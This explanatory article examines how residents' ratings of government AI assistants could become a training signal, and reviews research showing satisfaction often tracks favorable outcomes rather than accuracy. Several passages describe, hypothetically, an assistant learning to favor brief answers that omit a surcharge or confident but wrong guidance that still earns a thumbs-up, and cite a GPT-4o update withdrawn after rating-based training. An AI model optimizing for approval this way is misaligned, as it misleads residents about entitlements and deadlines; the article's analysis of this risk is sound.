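# When public satisfaction ratings become a training signal for government assistants

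## How could a resident's rating change what a government assistant says?

A government assistant is an AI system that a public body provides to answer residents' questions about its services, such as how to renew a passport, when a tax bill is due or who can claim help with childcare. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to follow which, and so can answer in ordinary sentences. Governments have long asked people to rate their services, and some now ask for ratings of these assistants too. A rating here means the resident's own judgment of an answer or a service, given as a thumbs-up, a star score or a survey reply.

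When a tax office's phone line scores badly, a manager can look into the cause. If the office uses a language model, the model's developers can also adjust how it answers, usually with methods that need a score. A measurement such as a resident's rating becomes a training signal once someone uses it to change what the model tends to say, whether by training the model or by choosing between versions of it. How this could happen depends on how the assistant produces its answers.

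### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, has unusually full public documentation. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, had a first prototype in July 2023. It officially launched the assistant in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release on 26 March, according to its announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked the assistant over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, who have to opt in to use the chat, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

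GDS uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant official text and the language model writes an answer from it. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 transparency record from GDS's parent department, DSIT, sets out the steps for the version then being tested. Software first rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, email address or card number. The language model then sorts the remaining questions by type, and the system handles greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer differently.

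For a question of the last type, a separate model converts the words into a long list of numbers that represents their meaning. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has already done this for about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, and a search finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A weighting scheme then ranks current and authoritative documents higher, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The chosen passages go to Claude, a language model from Anthropic, along with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that GDS staff write. Claude writes an answer with links to its sources, or a partial answer if the guidance covers only part of the question. Before the resident sees the draft, a language model checks it for tone, quality and any advice included by mistake.

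Somebody could change the assistant's behavior by changing the model itself, the system prompt, the sorting of questions, the weighting of documents or the final check. Only a change to the model requires training. The rest is text and settings that a small team can edit in an afternoon.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that fail address only part of the question. In a follow-up survey of app users, which drew 45 replies, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it.

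Perceived usefulness and accuracy are different measurements, and they need not move together. In 2023, nearly 70% of users already found the prototype useful, though the same early tests revealed weaknesses in accuracy and safety. The later survey was tiny and covered different people and a different version, so the comparison is weak evidence. Still, it seems that accuracy can improve a good deal without much effect on how useful people find the assistant.

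The White House launched the AI assistant America.gov on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration, which looks after much of the federal government's shared infrastructure, operates the site, which runs on the Grok and Gemini models (Scribner, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, 2026). It covers benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and residents can upload a letter from an agency and ask about it (Oberoi, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, 2026). It cannot file an application, and it declines some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. According to the site, forms, applications and renewals will be available by early 2027. President Trump has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, 2026).

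Singapore began testing Chat.Gov.SG in August 2026. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that the agencies behind it told reporters it does not replace helplines or officers. It summarizes official websites but does not submit applications or assess eligibility. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* refers users to the relevant agency or the official application portal to confirm whether they qualify. Yet the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* describes the assistant, developed with OpenAI, as making personalized recommendations based on people's needs and circumstances.

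The same tension exists outside Singapore. GDS states that its assistant does not attempt to give advice, while America.gov invites people to include their dates, state and circumstances for a better answer. A resident who enters an income and family size and asks about a benefit wants to know whether they qualify. An assistant that sets out the rules for exactly that income and family size comes close to telling them, even with a disclaimer.

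### What residents already rate

The most fine-grained ratings come from a control beside the answer. Oberoi found that America.gov users can rate each reply, much as they can in commercial chatbots, where the control is usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. GDS has relied on surveys after use. In its pilot of a prototype called AskCA, California collects participants' opinions and combines them to spot trends, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Research participant rights*.

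The United States also has a standing system of satisfaction surveys that predates these assistants. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules in *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), which is Section 280 of Circular A-11, its instructions to agencies. The section defines customer experience as the public's perceptions of, and overall satisfaction with, its dealings with an agency. It treats measures of that experience as equal in importance to measures of financial and operational performance. The rules require "High Impact Service Providers", federal bodies that OMB picks because they serve very many people or affect them heavily, to choose at least one priority service a year, survey people after they use it, and send the results to OMB every quarter for publication.

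OMB leaves the wording of the questions to separate guidelines. The federal guidance page *What is post-transaction customer feedback?* explains that these call for a question on satisfaction and one on trust, for instance whether the interaction increased the person's trust in the agency. Other questions cover what drives the experience: effectiveness, ease, efficiency, transparency and, if one was involved, the employee. The Department of Agriculture adds humanity and equity in its own guide to these surveys, and says one purpose of the surveys is for programs to act on the feedback to improve performance. Every item records the customer's own view, and none requires anyone to check whether the information the customer received was correct.

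A rating's usefulness for changing a model depends heavily on what is being rated. A thumbs-down on America.gov applies to one reply to one question, so a developer can pair the rating with that exchange and use it as data. A federal survey response, however, covers a whole transaction. OMB tells agencies that run only one survey to place it at or near the end of the service journey. By then, a person may have read three web pages, used an assistant, waited on hold and filled in a form, so a developer can't tell from a low score which of the assistant's sentences, if any, was to blame. The score could still serve as a target for a manager or a term in a contract.

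### Four routes, from the most direct to the least

A rating influences an assistant most directly when it is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the average reward has gone up. This average is the sum of each possible answer's probability times its reward.

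In an invented example, residents ask about passport fees, and the model gives a brief answer 40% of the time and a long one 60% of the time. Residents give a thumbs-up to 80% of the brief answers and 60% of the long ones. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. Training can't change residents' preferences, but it can raise the average by making brief answers more frequent. A model that always answered briefly would average 0.80. If the brief answers leave out a surcharge that the long ones mention, their reward stays the same unless residents notice the omission and rate them lower.

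Most users never rate anything, so developers often train a second model to predict what rating an answer would get and use its predictions as the reward. Training on one topic can also change answers on others, since the same internal settings produce all of them. A habit learned from passport questions may turn up in answers about disability benefits. Commercial developers have used ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o after doing so.

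No government is publicly known to train its assistant directly on residents' ratings, so any account of the effects is a prediction. Published documents rule out the practice for GOV.UK Chat, at least for the October 2025 version. DSIT states that the Government Digital Service (GDS) does not train or otherwise modify the Claude models it uses. GDS uses its sets of questions with ideal answers only for testing. Its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice states that Anthropic trains the model separately and has no access to residents' questions. GDS keeps the conversations for 12 months and uses analytics to improve the service, so ratings could still influence the assistant less directly.

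One way a resident's rating can change what an assistant says is through a live comparison between versions. An agency sends incoming questions at random to version A or version B, compares the share of good ratings, and keeps the winner. The ratings don't change either version, but residents end up with the one people rated higher. An agency that repeats this every month is selecting for ratings much as training would, only more slowly and from fewer options. To tell a version that satisfies 67% of raters from one that satisfies 64%, at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), an agency needs about 3,900 ratings of each. A survey with 45 replies is far too small for that, but a rating control on every reply on a national website could collect enough.

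The Government Digital Service (GDS) chooses between models, but not by residents' ratings, as far as its own account shows. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, told a reader of the GDS blog that the team had tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable waiting time. It is an open question whether any government runs live comparisons of models and judges them by residents' ratings.

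Staff can also read the scores and rewrite the system prompt to raise them. An instruction to "be encouraging" or "lead with what the person can claim" takes a minute to add and applies to every later answer. Britain's Government Digital Service has repeatedly rewritten its prompt, but ratings did not guide the wording. It says experts and automated tests assessed quality on criteria such as factual accuracy.

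The ratings do have some influence on the rest of the product, however. GDS wrote that it was pleased with its scores of 73% and 64% and thought it could raise them, for example with faster answers. The average answer took 10.7 seconds, and when the team showed 144 people answers at four different speeds, satisfaction rose as the answers came faster. Speeding up answers is a fairly harmless way to please residents, and GDS insists that accuracy comes first. Even so, it conflicts with the measures that keep answers correct, because the more capable models have been slower. GDS is considering showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of its guardrails, presumably because the final check now runs on the complete answer before the resident sees it.

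The least direct route would be for a government to pay its vendor partly according to residents' satisfaction, as organizations sometimes do with call centers. The vendor would then have a reason to use any of the other three methods on its own initiative, and the officials who signed the contract might never learn which. DSIT calls the arrangement under which GDS works with Anthropic a "Joint Innovation Vehicle" but gives no payment terms. It is not established whether contracts elsewhere tie payment for an assistant to its ratings.

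Other governments have disclosed much less about where feedback goes. Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament in August 2026 that agencies are responsible for analyzing feedback from digital channels (MDDI, 2026). SupportGoWhere tells users of Chat.Gov.SG that their feedback helps make the chatbot more useful over time, which could mean retraining the model, running a live comparison or rewriting the prompt.

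## Does a high satisfaction rating mean a good service?

An agency that uses ratings to adjust its assistant assumes that residents give better answers higher ratings. Researchers in public administration have debated this assumption for other services since at least the 1970s. They have compared ratings with street inspections, exam results and a case of embezzlement, and the findings seem to depend mostly on how much of the service raters can observe.

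### Performance minus expectation

Most of this research starts from the expectancy-disconfirmation model, which dominated research on private companies' customers for decades before anyone applied it to city services. In the model, people compare the service they believe they received with the service they expected. "Disconfirmation" is the researchers' word for the gap. A simple version is:

satisfaction = b × performance + c × (performance − expectation)

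Performance here means performance as the person perceives it. The weight b is how strongly people respond to the performance itself, and c is how strongly they respond to the gap.

In an invented example, b is 1, c is 0.5, and everything is scored out of ten. A resident expects an 8 and thinks the service was a 6, so satisfaction is 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 8) = 5. If the agency had persuaded the resident to expect only a 5, satisfaction with the same service would be 6 + 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 6.5. If the resident still expected an 8, the agency would have to raise its performance from 6 to 7 to get that rating. Lowering expectations by three points therefore raises the rating as much as improving the service by one point, and it is probably cheaper.

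Fuller versions of the model also let expectations affect satisfaction directly. People who know little about a service may rely on their expectations to judge it, so high expectations can produce high ratings. If the direct effect had a weight of 0.2 in the example, lowering the resident's expectation from 8 to 5 would add 1.5 points through the gap and subtract 0.6 directly, for a net gain of 0.9. With a direct weight above 0.5, lowering the expectation would reduce the rating.

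Gregg Van Ryzin first applied the model to city services in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004), which surveyed New Yorkers by telephone and found strong support for the model. He repeated the test on a national online panel in *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006). This time, the model held up when he measured the gap between expectations and performance by subtracting one from the other, but it failed when he used people's own reports of the gap. He concluded that this failure called into question the advice to managers that people had drawn from the first study.

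Some of the difficulty is algebraic. If expectations also have a direct weight, d, the equation becomes satisfaction = (b + c) × performance + (d − c) × expectation. A researcher who calculates the gap by subtraction can estimate the two combined weights but not b, c and d separately. In *The Effect of Performance Failures on User Satisfaction* (2025), Thau, Mikkelsen and Favero recount a 2021 argument by Nathan Favero and a colleague that disconfirmation isn't really distinct from performance and expectations. They also report that when Favero and others followed people's views over time, expectations were only weakly and briefly linked to satisfaction. If so, an agency that talked down its service might get only a small, brief rise in satisfaction.

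There is better evidence that performance affects satisfaction. Thau and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Zhang and others, which combined the results of many studies and found a generally strong relationship between the two. But they have reservations about the causal evidence, because in most of the studies with strong causal designs, researchers described a fictional service to people and asked how satisfied they would be with it. The people had almost nothing else to base an opinion on, so it would be surprising if the description didn't affect their answers.

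The agency that runs a government assistant also writes its introduction, which can shape users' expectations and therefore their ratings. According to a reply from the product manager on the Government Digital Service blog, new users of GOV.UK Chat see three messages about what the assistant is for, the need to double-check its answers, and how the service uses their conversations. The advice to double-check is sensible regardless of its effect on ratings. But if the team softened or strengthened it, satisfaction could change even if the answers stayed the same, and comparing scores from before and after would be misleading.

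### Do ratings follow measured quality?

Brian Stipak warned in 1979 that cities could misuse satisfaction as a performance indicator. He and other early researchers found weak or statistically insignificant links between residents' satisfaction with services and how well those services performed.

Van de Walle's review, *Explaining citizen satisfaction and dissatisfaction with public services* (2018), suggests several reasons why a high rating may not mean a good service. When people judge quickly, they mix up how the official treated them with whether they got what they wanted or were entitled to. Their general attitude to government also affects their ratings. People rate particular services considerably lower when interviewers first ask about public services in general. Some services get better ratings almost everywhere. American residents, for example, consistently rate fire departments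 above road repair, perhaps because they feel more sympathy for firefighters. Even people who have never used a service will usually rate it.

Satisfaction scores alone can't show whether a service has good staff or just handles easy claims. The Customer Experience Survey from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, DWP (2025), found that 87% of benefit customers were satisfied. The research company Ipsos interviewed 9,029 people who had been in contact with the department between April 2024 and March 2025. Satisfaction was 94% among people dealing with the State Pension and 77% among those dealing with Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The pension staff may be better at their jobs, but a pension claim also depends mostly on age and contribution record, while a claim for the other benefit involves evidence about a person's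 health. Among people claiming that benefit, 58% found the department's services easy to use, compared with 86% of pension customers.

Officials can also misread an accurate score. Olsen (2015), in *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction*, ran two experiments on hospital ratings with a nationally representative sample of 3,443 Danes. People who saw a dissatisfaction rate (such as 10% dissatisfied) judged the hospitals more harshly than people who saw the equivalent satisfaction rate (90% satisfied). The effect was smaller among people who had worked in a hospital or had seen satisfaction rates before. Olsen varied how the result was presented, not the survey question, so the experiments are more relevant to how officials use a score than to how residents arrive at one. The benefits department could have announced its 87% satisfaction rate as 13% dissatisfied, and a minister might well have reacted differently.

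There is also evidence that ratings track service quality. In 2008 Van Ryzin and colleagues compared New York City's official street inspections with a survey of residents, and found that residents tended to rate cleanliness higher where inspectors had given better scores. Both groups were looking at the same litter, so this is about as favorable a test as one could design. Still, it rules out the idea that ratings reflect only mood or politics.

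People can agree about which streets are dirtier without agreeing about how many are clean. A spokesperson for New York's sanitation department told the local news site The City (2023) that most New Yorkers don't believe the official figure of 92% clean streets, or the 95% from five years earlier. The figures come from inspectors who visit a random sample of streets and apply standards that some people find outdated, and the department itself considered the measure antiquated. So when ratings and an official measure disagree, the official measure may be wrong. Readers of the older studies that found weak links between the two should count this possibility in the ratings' favor.

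### A scandal in the middle of a survey

Thau and colleagues had an unusual chance to test whether satisfaction falls when people learn that a service has failed them. Denmark's National Board of Social Services gives grants to charities, social enterprises and local public bodies, and has to survey them about its performance. The 2018 survey opened on 1 October. On 9 October, news broke that a senior employee had embezzled 117 million kroner, about $18 million, over 25 years. She had invented projects, given applicants less than they asked for and kept the difference, and sometimes taken money directly from real projects. It became one of the biggest Danish news stories of the year. One organization suggested on national news that the fraud might explain why it had missed out on funding and had to lay off staff.

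The researchers had 460 replies from 2018, some from before news of the scandal and some from after. They couldn't just compare the two groups, because people who answer a survey at once may differ from people who need a reminder. So they used a second survey, carried out on the same dates in 2020 with 472 replies, to estimate the usual difference between early and late repliers. For example, if late repliers had scored the board 2 points lower than early ones in 2020 and 6 points lower in 2018, the estimated effect of the scandal would be a fall of 4 points.

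The main estimate was a fall of 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100, well within the range of chance. Given the margin of error, a drop of more than 7.5 points was unlikely. When the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of the people and organizations replying, the estimate became a rise of 2.1 points, and a drop of 5 or more looked unlikely. Long-standing users reacted no differently from newer ones. The result was less certain when the researchers used only replies from the days around 9 October. That estimate was a fall of 3.7 points, with a margin of error extending to a fall of about 14.

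The study had a 68% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or about 5 points, so it could have missed a modest fall in ratings. The order or framing of survey questions typically moves ratings by about the same amount. Even so, if one of the largest frauds in Scandinavian public life had no more effect than that, an agency can't count on its satisfaction score to reveal ordinary failures.

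The result has more charitable explanations. The main question was about the respondent's full experience of applying for, receiving and managing grants. Someone whose own application had gone smoothly could reasonably give the same score on 8 October and 10 October, even if the news appalled them. Some respondents mentioned the scandal in the final comment box. Others may have blamed one dishonest employee, or known the board so long that a single event hardly changed their opinion. Everyone surveyed had also received at least some money, because the board kept no records of unsuccessful applications. Organizations it had always refused might have been less forgiving.

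Users gave the board an average of 6.5 out of 10 across the two surveys. They may have described their own experience quite accurately, but they could learn almost nothing about the fraud from it. An organization that received a smaller grant than it had asked for had no way of knowing that an employee had pocketed the rest. Even this charitable reading is therefore discouraging for anyone thinking of using ratings to improve a service.

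### What a resident can check

New Yorkers can judge whether a street is dirty by looking at it, but they usually can't judge an answer about eligibility, because people mostly ask when they don't know the rule.

Suppose an assistant tells a new parent that they have three months to claim a payment, when the limit is one month. The answer is short, polite and clear, and links to an official page. The parent gives it a thumbs-up and puts the form aside until the end of the second month. The agency then rejects the claim, but the rating stays in the data as a success. In the model's terms, the mistake lowered the service's actual performance but not the performance the parent perceived, so satisfaction did not fall.

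The DWP survey asks customers about some things they know first-hand and others that most of them can't check. Customers know whether they had to contact the department more than once to explain the same thing, and 66% of those making a claim or reporting a change said they hadn't. They know whether a payment arrived when the department said it would, and 96% said it had. But 80% also agreed that staff had given them accurate information, and most of them can only have meant that it sounded right or that nothing had gone wrong yet.

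About 93% of customers said the department paid them the amount it had said it would. They can check that by comparing a letter with a bank statement. But if the department miscalculated an award and then paid the wrong amount it had promised, the customer would still truthfully say yes. Finding that error requires recalculating the award from the rules, as governments do when they measure payment accuracy.

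The same difference limits how much an improvement in accuracy can raise an assistant's ratings. GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90% accuracy would cut failing answers from 240 to 100 in every 1,000. Nobody knows what share of these failures residents notice, but if they notice one in ten, and each time give a bad rating instead of a good one, bad ratings caused by inaccuracy would fall from 24 to 10. An improvement of 14 percentage points in accuracy would then raise the share of good ratings by only 1.4 points.

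An agency relying on live comparisons would struggle to detect a change of that size. It would need more than 18,000 ratings of each version to distinguish 65.4% satisfaction from 64%. With fewer, it could easily keep the less accurate version by chance, or because that version had some small advantage that people do notice.

Speed is an advantage of that kind, since users can tell a three-second wait from a ten-second one. The Government Digital Service (GDS) didn't report how much satisfaction rose in its test of faster answers, so we can't calculate how much lost accuracy a faster answer could offset in the ratings. GDS accepted slower answers for the sake of accuracy and found the wait acceptable for users. A team that went by satisfaction alone would have had reason to choose a faster, less accurate model.

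GDS made another change that could lower the assistant's ratings. During the website pilot, some people phrased their questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. GDS now has it ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous, and the assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. A clarifying question should lead to a more accurate answer, but the resident has to read and type more to get it. A confident guess would please people sooner, but they would surely be pleased to get an answer instead of none, so the effect on ratings is hard to predict.

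### Ratings set against later results

Knowing what happened after people gave their ratings would help show whether a highly rated service was good. Universities have these records, because students rate their teachers at the end of a course and then take harder courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used data on 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007.

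At most universities this comparison would be unreliable, since good students may seek out good teachers. The academy assigns students to teachers at random. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. The teachers divide the marking by question, so one might mark question 1 for every student in the year, and a lenient teacher can't do much to raise the marks of their own class. All students must then take further courses in mathematics and engineering, where the academy again assigns them to teachers at random. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each calculus teacher's effect on results both in calculus and in the later courses.

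They then ranked the teachers on both estimates and on their average ratings from students. Ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus results and −0.31 with the effect on later results. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 opposite ones.) Students tended to give better ratings to teachers who helped them do well in the course they were taking, and worse ratings to teachers who prepared them well for the next one. The calculus teacher whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

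The pattern held for all six of Carrell and West's rating questions. The link with calculus results was statistically significant at the 5% level for every question, while the negative link with later results was significant at that level for three and only at the looser 10% level for the other three. The effects on learning were also small. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus scores by about 0.6% of the points available in the course, and the effect on later courses was similar in size. The two rankings of teachers had a strong negative correlation of −0.68, but the more direct estimate of the relationship wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. It is safer to conclude that ratings were a poor guide to lasting learning than that popular teachers generally did harm.

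Carrell and West acknowledge that they can only speculate about why students rated their teachers as they did. The teachers see the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught more closely to it. Associate and full professors had a worse effect on calculus results than lecturers did, but a better effect on later results. A student drilled for the exam feels well taught at the end of term, and may not discover what was missing until an engineering course a year later.

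The correlation of 0.36 between students' ratings and exam results means the ratings partly reflected something real that students could observe by the end of the course. A resident who rates an assistant's answer is in a similar position, but knows less than a student who has had months of classes. The resident has read only a few sentences and hasn't yet sent in the form.

Many American universities use student ratings in decisions about promotion and tenure, which gives teachers a reason to raise them. Carrell and West mention that teachers could do this by grading more easily or making the content less demanding. The academy's shared calculus exam largely prevented easier grading, but higher ratings were still linked to worse later results. A dean who promoted the best-rated calculus teachers there would, on average, have promoted people whose students did somewhat worse afterwards.

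### When money depends on the rating

The evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. Ashish Jha and colleagues reported in 2008 that US hospitals with higher patient ratings also gave somewhat better clinical care for the conditions they examined. Patients notice whether nurses come when called and whether anyone explains the medicines, and a hospital that does both well is probably well run in ways they can't see. But a correlation across hospitals doesn't mean that a hospital that sets out to raise its ratings will also improve its clinical care.

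The US government gives hospitals a financial reason to raise their patient survey scores. Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, uses a standard patient survey called HCAHPS as one part of a score that affects what it pays each hospital. According to the survey company PRC, the government withholds two percent of a hospital's basic payments under this program, known as value-based purchasing. Hospitals normally earn back more or less than that depending on their scores. For a hospital with $100 million a year in these payments, the government withholds $2 million for the whole program, of which the survey is one part.

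For some years, the survey answers that counted toward the score included patients' views on how well the hospital had managed their pain. Patients are the best judges of how much pain they are in. But doctors can often relieve pain quickly with opioids, and patients fill in the survey long before any addiction would become apparent. The American Hospital Association urged the government to stop using the questions for payment while it looked into concerns that they might create pressure to prescribe opioids. Medicare's administrators proposed to do so in July 2016, according to AHA (2016), and adopted the change later that year.

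The association represents the hospitals whose income depended on the answers, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its stated concern was also about pressure that the questions might create, which is not evidence that the payments had increased prescribing. The administrators' proposal is more telling than the association's argument. They proposed to stop paying hospitals for better answers about pain, but to keep asking patients about their pain treatment and publishing the results, and they were already testing new versions of the questions.

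## Do people rate a service higher when it gives them the answer they want?

People who are awarded disability benefits in Scotland rate the application process much more highly than people who are turned down. In the 2024–25 client survey by Social Security Scotland, which pays these benefits, 90% of successful applicants agreed that the agency had treated them fairly and respectfully throughout the application. Among unsuccessful applicants, 35% agreed, according to the tables in the Scottish Government's *Devolved disability benefits*.

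A favorable answer is the one the person hoped for, whether or not it is correct. The favorability gap is the share of good ratings after a favorable answer minus the share after an unfavorable one. The gap in the Scottish survey is 55 percentage points on fair treatment, and there are gaps on the survey's other questions too.

| Statement | Successful applicants who agreed | Unsuccessful applicants who agreed | Gap in points |
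|---|---|---|---|
| Staff trusted me | 91% | 50% | 41 |
| The agency treated me fairly and respectfully | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| The agency is open and honest | 83% | 28% | 55 |
| The application let me fully explain my (or my child's) circumstances | 80% | 23% | 57 |
| I can trust the agency | 86% | 26% | 60 |
| I understood why the agency made its decision | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| I agreed with the decision | 81% | 4% | 77 |

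In Social Security Scotland's *Client Satisfaction Survey 2024-2025 Summary Report* (2025), 78% of applicants across all benefits felt the agency had treated them fairly. The headline results, including this one, combine successful and unsuccessful applicants. About 8,500 successful and 3,000 unsuccessful applicants answered each question, except the one about staff, which the agency asked only of people who had been in contact with staff.

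The outcome of a claim seems to have affected how people remembered the application form. Refused applicants unsurprisingly disagreed with the decision, but they were also less likely to think the application had let them explain their circumstances. Only 23% of them thought so, compared with 80% of those who got the money. About nine in ten of the people in these tables had applied for the adult benefit, so most of them had answered the same questions, and they had done so before anyone decided their claims.

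Even so, some people who disagree with a refusal say they were treated fairly. Among unsuccessful applicants, 85% disagreed with the decision and 35% said the agency had treated them fairly. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of them must have said both.

### Before and after the decision

The Scottish applicants gave their views when they already knew the result. The US Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability benefits, also surveyed people who were still waiting. Each year it took separate random samples of applicants with a pending claim, applicants it had just approved and applicants it had just denied, and mailed them a questionnaire printed on two sides of one sheet. It sampled 26,000 claims for each group in 2007 and 2008, and 10,000 from 2009, spread equally over ten regions and then weighted to match the country. (These are fiscal years, which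 end in September.)

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Customer Service Satisfaction*, which covers these surveys from 2008 to 2018, counts people as satisfied if they rate the overall service excellent, very good or good, rather than fair, poor or very poor. The agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2010 Disability Initial Claims Report Card (DICRC) Survey*, a plan for a later round, reports that 92% of approved applicants were satisfied in 2008, compared with 84% of waiting applicants and 53% of denied ones. The matching plans for 2011, 2012 and 2014 give results for 2009, 2010 and 2012. Satisfaction among approved applicants was 92% in all four years. Among denied applicants it was 51% in 2009 and 2010 and 55% in 2012, so the gap stayed between 37 and 41 percentage points.

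If applicants who were later approved and those who were later denied were equally satisfied while they waited, approval raised satisfaction by 8 points in 2008 and denial lowered it by 31. But people with weak claims or an unhelpful local office could have been less satisfied from the start.

This can explain only part of the gap. The agency expected to approve 36% of claims. Suppose all of those applicants were satisfied while waiting. The 84% of applicants who were satisfied at that point would then include 48% who were later denied. Denied applicants made up 64% of the total, so three quarters of them would have been satisfied before the decision. Their satisfaction would still have fallen by 22 points, from 75% to 53%.

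This calculation treats the people who replied as typical of their group, although denied applicants replied much less often than the others. Other things happened between the two measurements, such as medical examinations, more waiting and a letter that may have been hard to follow. But approved applicants went through much of this too, and they were more satisfied than the people still waiting.

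The outcome also mattered far more than the region. Across the ten regions in 2008, satisfaction ranged from 87% to 93% among approved applicants and from 47% to 58% among denied ones. The lowest regional figure for approved applicants was therefore 29 points above the highest for denied applicants.

An official who combined the two groups could easily misread the result. The agency expected to approve 44.4% of claims in the New York region and 29.6% in the Atlanta region. If both regions had matched the national ratings for each outcome, overall satisfaction after a decision would have been about 70% in New York and 64.5% in Atlanta, a gap of nearly six points caused only by New York approving more claims.

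Applicants who disagree with a denial can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The agency also surveyed people who had been through these hearings, sampling 15,000 who had won and 15,000 who had lost. Both groups got the same questions, except for one about the decision notice. The Social Security Administration's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2017 Hearing Process Report Card (HPRC) Survey* reports that 85% of the winners and 40% of the losers were satisfied with the agency's service, apparently in 2013. The plan for 2018 repeats both figures but refers to the 2015 survey. The regional ranges are also identical, so somebody may have copied the old table.

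The agency had already turned down the people who won at these hearings, and they had to wait for a judge to reverse the decision. By most standards they had worse service than people approved at the first attempt, but their satisfaction was only 7 points lower than the 92% in the initial surveys. It was 32 points higher than among people who had just received a first denial in 2008. The comparison is loose, because the surveys covered different people in different years, and a hearing gives applicants a chance to speak to a judge. Some winners may also have become more ill since the first decision, so the first denial wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a late approval seems to undo most of the drop in satisfaction that follows a denial.

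### Did refused applicants get worse service?

Lower ratings from refused applicants don't show bias if those applicants got worse service, as some surely did. Child Poverty Action Group's *Scottish benefit appeals* (2026) cites official statistics showing that 53% of appeals since the launch of Scotland's adult disability benefit have gone in the applicant's favor. Someone who loses a benefit because an official overlooked a doctor's letter has good reason to call the process unfair.

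The 53% can serve as a deliberately high guess at the error rate for all refusals, because people choose whether to appeal, and those with strong cases or good advisers are presumably more likely to do so. If 53% of the refused applicants in the survey deserved the benefit, and none of them said the agency had treated them fairly, then all the favorable answers came from the other 47%. About 75% of that group would have called their treatment fair, which is still 15 points below the figure for successful applicants. On the question about explaining one's circumstances, the same assumptions leave a gap of about 30 points.

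Apart from any wrong decisions, successful and unsuccessful applicants may also have differed in how much contact they had with staff. About 53% of the successful applicants in the survey answered the question for people who had been in contact with staff, compared with 39% of the unsuccessful ones. The Scottish Government's evaluation found that applicants valued the chance to explain their condition to staff, and many refused applicants said they would have liked that chance. If fewer of them got it, part of the gap in ratings accurately reflects a worse experience.

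The form may also have suited some people better than others. Among applicants with a social or behavioral condition, 52% thought the application let them explain their circumstances fully, compared with 70% of those with a mobility problem. A form that captures a condition badly could cause both the refusal and the poor rating, in which case the applicant is remembering the form accurately. This probably explains some of the 57-point gap on that question, but the difference between the two conditions is only 18 points.

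The evaluation concludes that its evidence can't separate the effects of the decision-making policy from those of day-to-day operations, personal circumstances and the result. The interviews have the same problem. In research commissioned by the Scottish Government, people who described the process positively tended to be those who had succeeded.

Appeal results could help show whether low ratings reflect bad decisions or disappointment. The agency would need to link each person's survey answers to the tribunal's later decision, and compare people whose refusal the tribunal upheld with people whose refusal it overturned. If low ratings mainly reflected bad decisions, people who were correctly refused would rate the agency almost as highly as successful applicants do. If they mainly reflected disappointment, both refused groups would give similarly low ratings. The agency would have to collect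 the ratings before the appeal, since the outcome would presumably affect them too. The comparison would also leave out people who never appealed.

### When no is the right answer

Doctors face a clearer version of this problem, because patients can ask for something that would do no good or even cause harm. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, a survey of 1,050 American physicians, explains that physicians should refuse inappropriate requests, but that earlier studies suggested refusals make patients less satisfied, which can affect physicians' income and how others judge the quality of their work. The conflict may be strongest in managed care, where insurers limit which treatments they pay for and patients suspect that doctors are refusing in order to save money. Applicants could easily suspect a benefits agency of refusing them for the same reason.

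Clinicians elsewhere describe similar reactions. *Determinants of clinician and patient to prescription of antimicrobials* reports interviews in southern Malawi in which almost all the clinicians said patients thought them incompetent if they refused to prescribe antimicrobials, the group of drugs that includes antibiotics. One said such patients would rather go to another clinician or another hospital. If so, patients may have judged some clinicians incompetent for making a skilled decision.

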